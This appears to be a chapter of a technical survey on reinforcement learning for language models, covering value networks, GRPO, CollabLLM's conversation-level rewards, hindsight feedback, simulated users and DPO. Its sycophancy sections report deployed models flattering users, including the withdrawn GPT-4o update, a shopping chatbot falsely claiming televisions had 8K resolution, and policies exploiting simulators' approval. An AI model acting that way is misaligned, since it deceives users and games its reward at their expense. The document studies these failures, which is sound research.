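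Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates advantages with a second network, called the value network. This is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, an estimate of the average final reward under the current policy. That average changes as the policy changes, so developers have to keep training the value network.

Suppose training has just begun, the policy still equals the reference model, and the value network is perfect. Its forecast is 0.35 at the start and 1.17 after "Astronauts". The simplest advantage is the final reward minus the forecast before the token:

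| Answer written | Advantage of "Astronauts" | Advantage of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| B, reward 1 | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 | "landed": 1 − 1.17 = −0.17 |
| C, reward 2 | 2 − 0.35 = 1.65 | "flew": 2 − 1.17 = 0.83 |

"Landed" gets a negative advantage even though B is better than the average answer, because "Astronauts" had already raised the forecast. *OPPO* (2026) treats the ideal credit for a token as the change in value that it causes. "Astronauts" raises the forecast by 0.82 whichever answer follows, and "flew" raises it by 0.83. Together they account for the 1.65 by which C's score exceeds the starting forecast.

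The table leaves out the KL penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over the tokens.

GRPO doesn't use the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's score. Every token in an answer gets the difference as its advantage. If a group consists of A, A, B and C, the average is 0.75 and every token in B gets an advantage of 0.25. This makes "Landed" more likely as well as "Astronauts". Over many groups, C's larger advantage corrects this, but the learning signal is noisier than with a value network.

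GRPO and similar methods have largely displaced value networks because they are simpler to run and often do better when a value network forecasts badly. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, argue for bringing value networks back with extra information the policy can't see. On Sudoku, they gave the value network the solved grid, so it no longer had to solve much of the puzzle to evaluate a move. This improved the policy more than an ordinary value network or a group average did. On a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the ordinary value network did slightly worse than the group average, but one that was also given the group's other answers and their rewards beat both.

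Another option is to measure values by sampling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which stops at points within an answer, has the policy generate several continuations from each, and averages their rewards. This avoids a value network's errors but requires many more samples. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It arranges a group's answers in a tree and assigns extra credit where they branch. In the example, it would compare "landed" with "flew" at the point where B and C separate.

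### Guiding a frozen model

A value function can also guide the model while it is writing. The reference model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a smaller model estimates the value of each candidate, and the program combines the two with the next-token rule. The choice of each token then reflects its likely consequences, without any change to the reference model's weights.

Zhou and colleagues trained such a guide on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The guided model wrote the first part of a solution, the reference model finished it without guidance, and the guide learned to predict the reward. They repeated the process so that the guide was also trained on partial solutions written under its own guidance.

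A guide with 1 billion weights raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics from 69.1% to 78.4%. On harder competition problems, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a guide three times as large reached 64.1%. An earlier method that used average rewards was less accurate in every comparison that used 8-billion-weight models, and it drifted at least twice as far from the reference model. On the competition problems, it made Llama 3 8B slightly worse than it was without guidance.

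Zhou and colleagues' guide also brought accuracy close to 100% on the path puzzle, where models trained on next-token prediction learn a shortcut and pick the first step at random. The earlier method did too. Average rewards are enough for this puzzle because no continuation can succeed after a wrong first step. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, stayed at chance or below. Zhou and colleagues suspect that transformers have trouble unlearning the shortcut.

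An ordinary reward model is a poor guide for choosing each token because it has learned only from complete answers. A program could finish the answer for every candidate token and score the results, but this is very slow. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) instead train a reward model that assigns a probability to each next token. Its score for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and it learns from the usual human comparisons. To choose a token, the program raises the reward model's probability for each candidate to the power 1/β, multiplies it by the reference model's probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

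That shortcut can miss the exact solution. A guide whose scores matched the rewards in the moon-landing example would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and "Astronauts" a total of 0.91. Combining this with the reference model at β = 1 gives the word a probability of 0.81 instead of the exact 0.60, because the guide's total doesn't reflect how rarely the reference model goes on to write C. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the method still clearly outperformed earlier guided methods, and a guide with 7 billion weights could steer a model with 70 billion.

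### When good demonstrations are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) investigates what a score adds when the training text already contains good solutions, but few of them. The main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Long demonstrations show the running product after each number, while short ones give only the final answer. Neural networks easily learn the individual steps but find it extremely hard to learn to calculate the product in one step.

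Suppose 25% of the demonstrations are long. Next-token training teaches the model to reproduce that share, so it writes long, correct solutions 25% of the time and guesses the rest. Half the guesses are right, so its accuracy is 62.5%.

Always taking the most likely token lowers accuracy to 50%. Long solutions begin by copying the first number, and a short guess matches that number half the time. After the model writes that number, long solutions account for 0.25 of the probability and short guesses for 0.375. Stopping therefore has a probability of 60%, so the model stops. It would continue only if more than a third of the demonstrations were long.

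A simple form of reinforcement learning has the model write solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. All the long solutions are correct but only half the guesses are, so one round raises the share of long solutions from 25% to 40%, which is enough to pass the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long solution, so if only 1% of the demonstrations were long, six rounds would be enough. The token that continues the calculation becomes more likely because it leads to correct answers more often.

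Tsilivis and colleagues proved the result for a simplified model made of linear predictors, provided the share of long demonstrations doesn't shrink exponentially as the list gets longer. They found the same pattern in transformers. When the list had 50 numbers and 25% of the demonstrations were long, accuracy was still about 50% after roughly 10 million training sequences. Reinforcement learning raised it to 100% almost immediately, even when the reward depended only on the final answer.

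Small models that learned to multiply five-digit numbers went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics, leaving the reasoning out of 95% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to match that of a version fine-tuned with the reasoning in every example.

The result supports adding evaluation to likelihood, but it does not specifically support using a learned reward model, because the rewards came from exact checks. A less reliable evaluator would give long solutions a smaller advantage. Selecting better training text could also have worked, since next-token training alone solved the task when 75% of the demonstrations were long. On seven-digit multiplication with 10% long demonstrations, the model learned nothing useful from the long examples during next-token training in any of three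 runs, so reinforcement learning failed too.

### Answers that the reference model never writes

The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, because the function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, *The Invisible Leash*, 2025). But the probability of a whole answer is a product of many such numbers and can be "astronomically small" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

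If an answer has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and an evaluator can't reward an answer that is never sampled. Even with the exact solution at β = 1, the evaluator would need to score that answer about 21 points above every alternative to give it an even chance. The limit is less strict for a trained network because it uses the same weights for every prompt and may learn from one problem how to solve another.

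Wu and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning with exact checks, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. After training, one model with 1.5 billion weights solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a graph-colouring task, training raised the single-attempt accuracy of a model from the same series from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model solved 30%.

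They also trained one model on the same mathematics collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with a single attempt, against 36.0% for fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, against 55.2% for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can teach a model solutions that it would almost never have written for an evaluator to score.

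## Preferences about what happens after the reply

A score for a finished answer can affect the probability of every word in it, but it doesn't measure what happens after the answer ends, which people often care about too. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler. The conversation goes well if she soon has a letter she is happy to send, but she also wants the landlord to repair the boiler. She could enjoy the conversation and end up with a letter that cites the wrong law, or find it tedious and still get the boiler repaired.

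A reward model trained on single replies doesn't by itself cover how the conversation continues or how the advice turns out, because its raters made their choices before anyone had written a second message or acted on the advice. Raters can still guess what would follow. A rater who thinks a clarifying question would save the tenant trouble may prefer it to a quick draft, and the reward model can learn that preference. Single-reply ratings therefore partly reflect raters' forecasts, and a reply can make those forecasts more optimistic without improving the outcome.

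### When good replies make a worse conversation

Suppose the tenant's first message leaves out that she lives in Scotland and has already complained twice. One assistant drafts a letter at once and has to revise it as each fact emerges. Another asks where she lives and what she has tried, then writes one letter. Some invented scores between 0 and 1 show how judgments of the replies and of the conversation can disagree:

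| Assistant | Scores of single replies | Total | Score of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts at once | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Asks first | 0.4, 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The assistant that drafts at once has the higher total and the higher average, 0.73 against 0.65. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the score of one reply, R(reply | conversation so far), from the score of the whole conversation given what the user wants, R\*(conversation | goal). Raising the sum of the reply scores doesn't guarantee a higher conversation score, and in the example the two move in opposite directions.

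Ordinary training treats each reply separately, so it compares 0.8 for the draft with 0.4 for the questions and doesn't count the better letter that the questions make possible. A developer could also credit each reply with the scores of later replies, but in this example drafting immediately would still have the higher total. Wu and colleagues describe an article whose introduction and conclusion are each helpful in isolation but don't fit together. If each score measures only how good a section is on its own, planning ahead to maximise the total won't improve the fit.

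*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) tested the problem in simulated conversations. A contextual bandit is a learner that sees a situation, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. Here the situation was the type of user, such as a child or an expert, and the action was to set how much weight the assistant gave to being helpful and to avoiding harm. A language model played the user for five turns and scored each reply. A second language model then judged whether that user would be satisfied with the whole conversation.

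Choosing the weights from verdicts on whole conversations gave the best conversations. Optimising each reply did worse, because some replies were acceptable on their own but harmed the conversation over five turns. Language models simulated the users and judged the conversations, so the experiment shows that acceptable replies can make a conversation worse, but not how often this happens with people.

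### Scoring a reply by the conversations that follow

Wu and colleagues' training method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by what tends to come after it. The program simulates several continuations from each candidate reply, scores each resulting conversation, and takes the average:

score(reply) = E[ R\*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation) ]

This is a value function whose horizon extends past the reply. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays the user. The developers give it the user's goal, which the assistant cannot access, and instruct it to copy the style of the user's earlier messages and behave as users typically do. They cap the number of further turns to simulate to limit the cost.

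The score for a conversation has three parts:

R\* = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success measures how well the final document, program or answer matches a reference solution. The second part is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its severity. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues note that the method needs no additional reward model. The method therefore supports only the weak form of the argument, that training needs some evaluation beyond likelihood.

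The CollabLLM paper trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to help simulated users reproduce articles from the website Medium, write programs and solve hard mathematics problems. The table compares the trained model with the starting model and with the starting model prompted to ask questions. The CollabLLM column shows a version trained on pairs of replies ranked by their simulated scores.

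| Measure | Starting model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: overlap with the original | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Articles: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Articles: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programs: passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Programs: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Programs: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
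| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Task success was on average 18.5% higher than with prompting alone, though the gain on programming and mathematics was only two to four percentage points. Interactivity improved more, by 46.3%, but this is less surprising because the training rewarded high interactivity ratings from a language model.

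On the article task, Wu and colleagues also varied how many simulated future turns the score included. They tested three scores based only on the immediate reply: a judge's rating of its helpfulness, task success alone, and the full formula with no simulated turns. All three did worse than scores that included one, two or three future turns. Adding turns generally helped, and two gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

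In one programming conversation, for example, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into tokens with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The starting model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, none of which the user had requested. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test.

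One first reply was a quick draft of a program, and the other asked questions. The judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the draft. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the draft was wrong and the questions weren't a program. The questions scored much higher when the scoring looked ahead two or three turns.

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can also make it ask too often. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the starting model. But it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%.

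*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and that the models tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. The paper's training method rewards a question for the missing details it uncovers immediately and for the quality of the answers it later makes possible, and subtracts a penalty for each turn. The trained model asked for the missing information on more than 88% of vague queries, without asking too many questions on complete ones.

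Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited online. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document very good, compared with 39% for the starting model. Ratings of the starting model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One user of the starting model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and one CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

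These results are good evidence that scoring whole conversations improves conversations with real people. Participants gave their ratings as soon as they finished, so the study didn't measure whether a personal statement later got anyone a place or a job.

### Dividing the credit among turns

When a conversation gets a single score at the end, the simplest approach is to give every reply the same credit, as GRPO does with the tokens of an answer. A mistake that a later reply repaired then gets full credit. CollabLLM avoids this by simulating what follows each reply, which takes a lot of compute.

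Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's next message to help judge what an agent just did. Their agents handle customer-service requests. A program checks at the end whether the agent changed the company's database correctly, and this check carries the most weight. The agent also gains credit for what it did since the user's previous message if the user confirms a step or supplies a requested detail, and loses credit if the user challenges it, asks for clarification or changes their mind.

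Compared with training on the final result alone, this raised the average success rate over nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-weight model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-weight model. Most of the gain came from telecoms tasks. The larger model went from 26% to 84% on one set of these, but got worse on two sets of retail tasks. The smaller model's gain disappeared when the researchers moved each reaction to a neighbouring turn or randomised its sign, so the timing and meaning of the reactions evidently mattered. However, the simulated user labelled its own reactions in private notes, which real users don't provide.

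Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use final scores to learn how to divide credit among turns. They train an implicit reward model, a language model whose token probabilities are compared with those of a reference model to give each token a value. These values add up to a prediction of the final score. The researchers total the values for each turn and convert the totals into shares of the credit. If three turns have totals of 2, 1 and 0, a standard conversion gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. In a mathematics tutoring conversation, an early turn that cleared up an ambiguity ranked highest from the twentieth training step onwards. The values of individual tokens kept fluctuating, which suggests that turns are a more reliable unit than tokens for assigning credit.

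Other evidence suggests that fine divisions matter less. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of assigning rewards to turns in eight simulated environments, and found that how they scored the whole conversation consistently mattered more. One effective approach gave less credit for later progress. With a discount factor of 0.8 per turn, for example, progress in the fourth turn counts about half as much as in the first. Zhao and colleagues may have got different results because their method added information from the user, whereas the turn rewards in *UserRL* recorded progress that the conversation score already included.

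People's ratings of whole conversations are also surprisingly hard to learn from. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, had people rate single turns and whole conversations that mixed text with pictures. Replies with high scores could still drift from what the user wanted and leave out important steps. Yet models trained on the turn ratings captured people's preferences better than models trained directly on the conversation ratings. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use an AI judge to score the conversation.

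### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising a weak business plan or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. It is the main case in which a reader's immediate approval conflicts with their long-term interests. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that raters sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to truthful ones, and that reward models trained on such judgments did too. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated their likelihood of using a model again for similar questions 13% higher when it was sycophantic, although the sycophancy could impair their judgment.

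OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

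Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

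OpenAI's account shows that collecting more approval from real users can make a model worse. The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause, since each change had looked beneficial separately. The primary reward had restrained the same behaviour, so the problem was what one of the signals measured and how much weight it had, not the use of rewards in general.

Later evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to that update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases had more thumbs-up ratings than average.

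Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, so it didn't reliably discourage such responses.

### Ratings collected after the consequences

A user's rating at the end of a conversation depends partly on how the user expects things to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried collecting ratings after users had seen a simulated outcome, which they call hindsight feedback.

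In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. Utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the shopper pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the utility is 0.8.

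A large language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. When it judged them immediately, training increased satisfaction, but average utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging, training increased both satisfaction and utility, and the chatbot truthfully said none of the televisions was suitable.

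Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return the product.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
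| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings in the first row are nearly equal, so they would have given a reward model almost no signal favouring the better adviser. In the versions of the experiment that used a reward model, hindsight changed only the labels. A model trained on the hindsight labels can still score a conversation as soon as it ends, but it predicts what the user will think later.

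Hindsight works well here because the outcome is quick and easy to check. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, as long as the chatbot's words don't affect the simulated outcome. An inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice, though. They also acknowledge that consequences with many stages would need a more elaborate method.

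### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

CollabLLM and hindsight feedback both depend on simulated users during training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 service tasks. It combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which CollabLLM used, scored 72.1.

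The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and seldom showed realistic frustration. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators' ratings were also too generous, and GPT-5.1 overestimated overall quality by 18% of the scale. Training with such simulators could teach an assistant to ask too few questions if they volunteer details that real users would leave out, or too many if they answer more patiently than real users would.

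A policy may also learn to exploit the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulators agree with an assistant's mistakes, so training can favour the simulator's approval over success at the task. To address this, it proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators did better than those trained with simulators that were only prompted.

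Some results do carry over to people, so the objection isn't decisive. CollabLLM kept its advantage with people, and Qian and colleagues' models sometimes performed better with real users, who offered helpful guidance. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which gives its simulators profiles of different users, concludes that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. A simulator may be able to show that a question will save two rounds of revision but unable to predict how someone will feel in a month.

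### Following people for weeks or months

The alternative is to observe what happens to real users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

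People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and found its conversations more helpful. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Session ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left people less satisfied with their social lives, although the difference was small and the result was exploratory.

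In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood during conversations, but that this benefit faded over time and their long-term wellbeing did not improve.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, but only 439 completed the second survey about a year later. Using the service for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but nobody had assigned people to use it, so other differences between users may have contributed.

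Later outcomes can still be measured well enough to evaluate a whole product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a wellbeing app for students. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, and found that positive mood and sense of belonging improved relative to a control group.

Training a policy on such outcomes is much harder. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes roughly 400 people in each group, and the result compares two chatbots without scoring any of the thousands of replies those people read. A training run may need hundreds of thousands of scores for individual replies.

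As a compromise, Rastogi and colleagues suggest training most of the system on plentiful short-term feedback and using scarce long-term feedback to choose among a few variants of it. In a numerical example, using short-term data to determine 49 of 50 parameters reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. This reduction depends on the short-term policy already being close to the best long-term one, and their experiments used simulated long-term rewards.

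### Manipulation and paternalism

A later outcome may not benefit the user. Rastogi and colleagues' examples of long-term goals include subscription renewal, which matters most directly to the company. Sycophancy makes people more inclined to come back, so a developer who trained for longer-term outcomes by rewarding return visits could make a model more sycophantic.

Rewarding later outcomes can also train an assistant to change the user. One of Qian and colleagues' environments rewards a model for shifting a simulated user's attitude towards a disputed claim. Persuasion is the stated task in that environment, but an assistant trained to increase later satisfaction could learn a similar skill, such as lowering people's expectations or talking them into being content with a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues' protection against this depends on keeping the outcome separate from what the assistant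 said, which is harder when the user keeps consulting the same assistant for weeks.

A developer who trains a chatbot not to be sycophantic may protect users from their own short-term choices, but also overrides those choices. Most of the people who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots preferred the sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs can disempower them even with good intentions. They also accept that users' approval of conversations in which this happens may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

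Asking users to judge a reply after its consequences have occurred is less paternalistic than having a developer choose a measure of wellbeing for them, but it only works for consequences that users can recognise. The tenant can tell whether her letter got the boiler repaired, but she may not notice that months of sympathetic conversation with an assistant have made her less satisfied with her friends.

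## Whether comparisons can train the model without a separate evaluator

Whether a comparison records a first impression or a judgment made after seeing the consequences, a developer still has to train the language model on it. Developers usually fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and use its method, DPO, to train the language model directly on the comparisons. This result is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that a base model needs a separate evaluator.

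### How DPO removes the reward model

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log[ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, but it is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The last term therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other:

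P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β log[ π(A) / π_ref(A) ] − β log[ π(B) / π_ref(B) ] )

DPO trains the policy on comparisons with the same loss as an ordinary reward model, except that the score comes from the policy itself instead of a separate network. This score, called the implicit reward, is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It is high when the policy has become more likely to write answer y than the reference model was.

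In the moon-landing example, the three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the best policy changed their probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The implicit rewards of that policy are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. Each is 0.56 below the original reward, so the differences between the answers' rewards stay the same, and so do the predicted choices.

At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the formula gives each response in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. If a rater prefers B to A, training raises the probability of B relative to A. If 73% of raters prefer B, the average loss is lowest when B's implicit reward is one point above A's. The two-stage route arrives at the same difference.

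*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO also takes less memory and is much easier to implement, because the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. DPO still needs people's judgments, and it assumes, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that one scale fits all of them. It is therefore consistent with the weak form of the argument, that training needs some evaluation beyond likelihood, but it contradicts the strong form.

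### Answers that nobody compared

DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the comparisons. Suppose raters compare A with B but never see C. The loss is lowest when the policy writes B about 0.97 times as often as A. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 for A, B and C meet this condition, but so do 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. In the second case, the policy nearly always writes an answer that nobody has judged, and it writes B, the preferred answer, less often than the reference model does.

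In the two-stage route, the reward model has to score C. With a score of 0, the KL penalty keeps C's probability at about 3.5%, but a mistaken score of 5 raises it to 84%. The result therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores an unfamiliar answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* concludes that DPO allows every solution that the two-stage route allows, and some others. It also reports that DPO can perform significantly worse when the policy's answers differ from those in the comparisons.

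*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a condition that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes. It proves that when the condition fails, the best policy under the KL penalty no longer has the lowest DPO loss, so DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives.

### When the two routes must agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training directly on comparisons and training through a separate reward model give the same result under ideal conditions. The main condition is that any set of scores a reward model can produce must also be available as the log-probabilities of some policy, and vice versa. Training must also find the exact optimum at each stage.

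Training a reward model and training a policy directly both minimise the same loss on the same comparisons. If both methods search the same set of scoring rules, they find the same best rule. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy closest to the distribution that this rule defines. One of the available policies already produces that distribution, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy that direct training would have found.

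The simplest version of the theorem has no reference model. The version with a reference model also assumes that the available policies include the best solutions to the training problem. Neither version depends on the number of comparisons or how well they cover the possible answers. For example, if a reward model can give the unseen answer C any score, the two-stage route leaves C's probability as undetermined as DPO does.

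Swamy and colleagues add an argument based on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A reward model is the result of processing comparisons, so it can lose information about human judgments but can't add any. Sampling more answers from the policy doesn't help either, because the reward model's scores for those answers are guesses based on the old comparisons. For example, when InstructGPT's reward model scored the policy's answers, it added no human judgments to those the contractors had already made.

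This argument doesn't apply if a developer asks people to compare the policy's new answers, because those comparisons add information. But the developer can use them for DPO just as well as for training a reward model.

### When one of the networks is too limited

The condition that reward models and policies can express the same things often fails in practice. OpenAI trained a policy with 175 billion weights using a reward model with 6 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with unlimited comparisons when one of the networks, or both, can't represent the ideal solution:

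| Network that falls short | Better route |
|---|---|
| Neither | No difference |
| Policy only | Two-stage, or no difference |
| Reward model only | DPO, or no difference |
| Both, in matching ways | No difference |
| Both, in different ways | Depends on the case |

If the policy network can't represent the ideal policy but the reward network can represent the true reward, the two-stage method can still learn that reward and then find the best policy available. DPO may settle on a worse one, and collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers can't always fix this. If both networks have matching limitations, however, DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both the two-stage method and standard DPO.

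Shi and colleagues found a case where the reward model does better with limited data, even when both networks are adequate. Suppose the true reward depends on only 10 of 10,000 features. A reward model fitted to use few features has an error proportional to 10 × log(10,000), or about 92, divided by the number of comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to 10,000 divided by that number. Leaving constants aside, DPO would need about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, because a simple rule for scoring answers can correspond to a complex policy.

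The example relies on a reward model designed for this kind of rule. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that it requires unusual reward models and a fitting method tailored to the answer. The example proves that a large advantage is possible, but ordinary networks may not have one.

### An experiment with everything else held equal

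Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes agree in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with Reddit posts and comparisons from the 2020 summarisation study. The policies and the reward model all started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 comparisons, so the set-up was close to the theorem's.

The researchers used the same loss and settings for both routes, so only the training pairs differed. For the direct route, they ran ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. For the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model, trained on the same comparisons, ranked them. The researchers then paired the top summary with the bottom one for each post and ran DPO on these new pairs, a procedure known as online DPO.

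GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with ones that people had written. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion weights | 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
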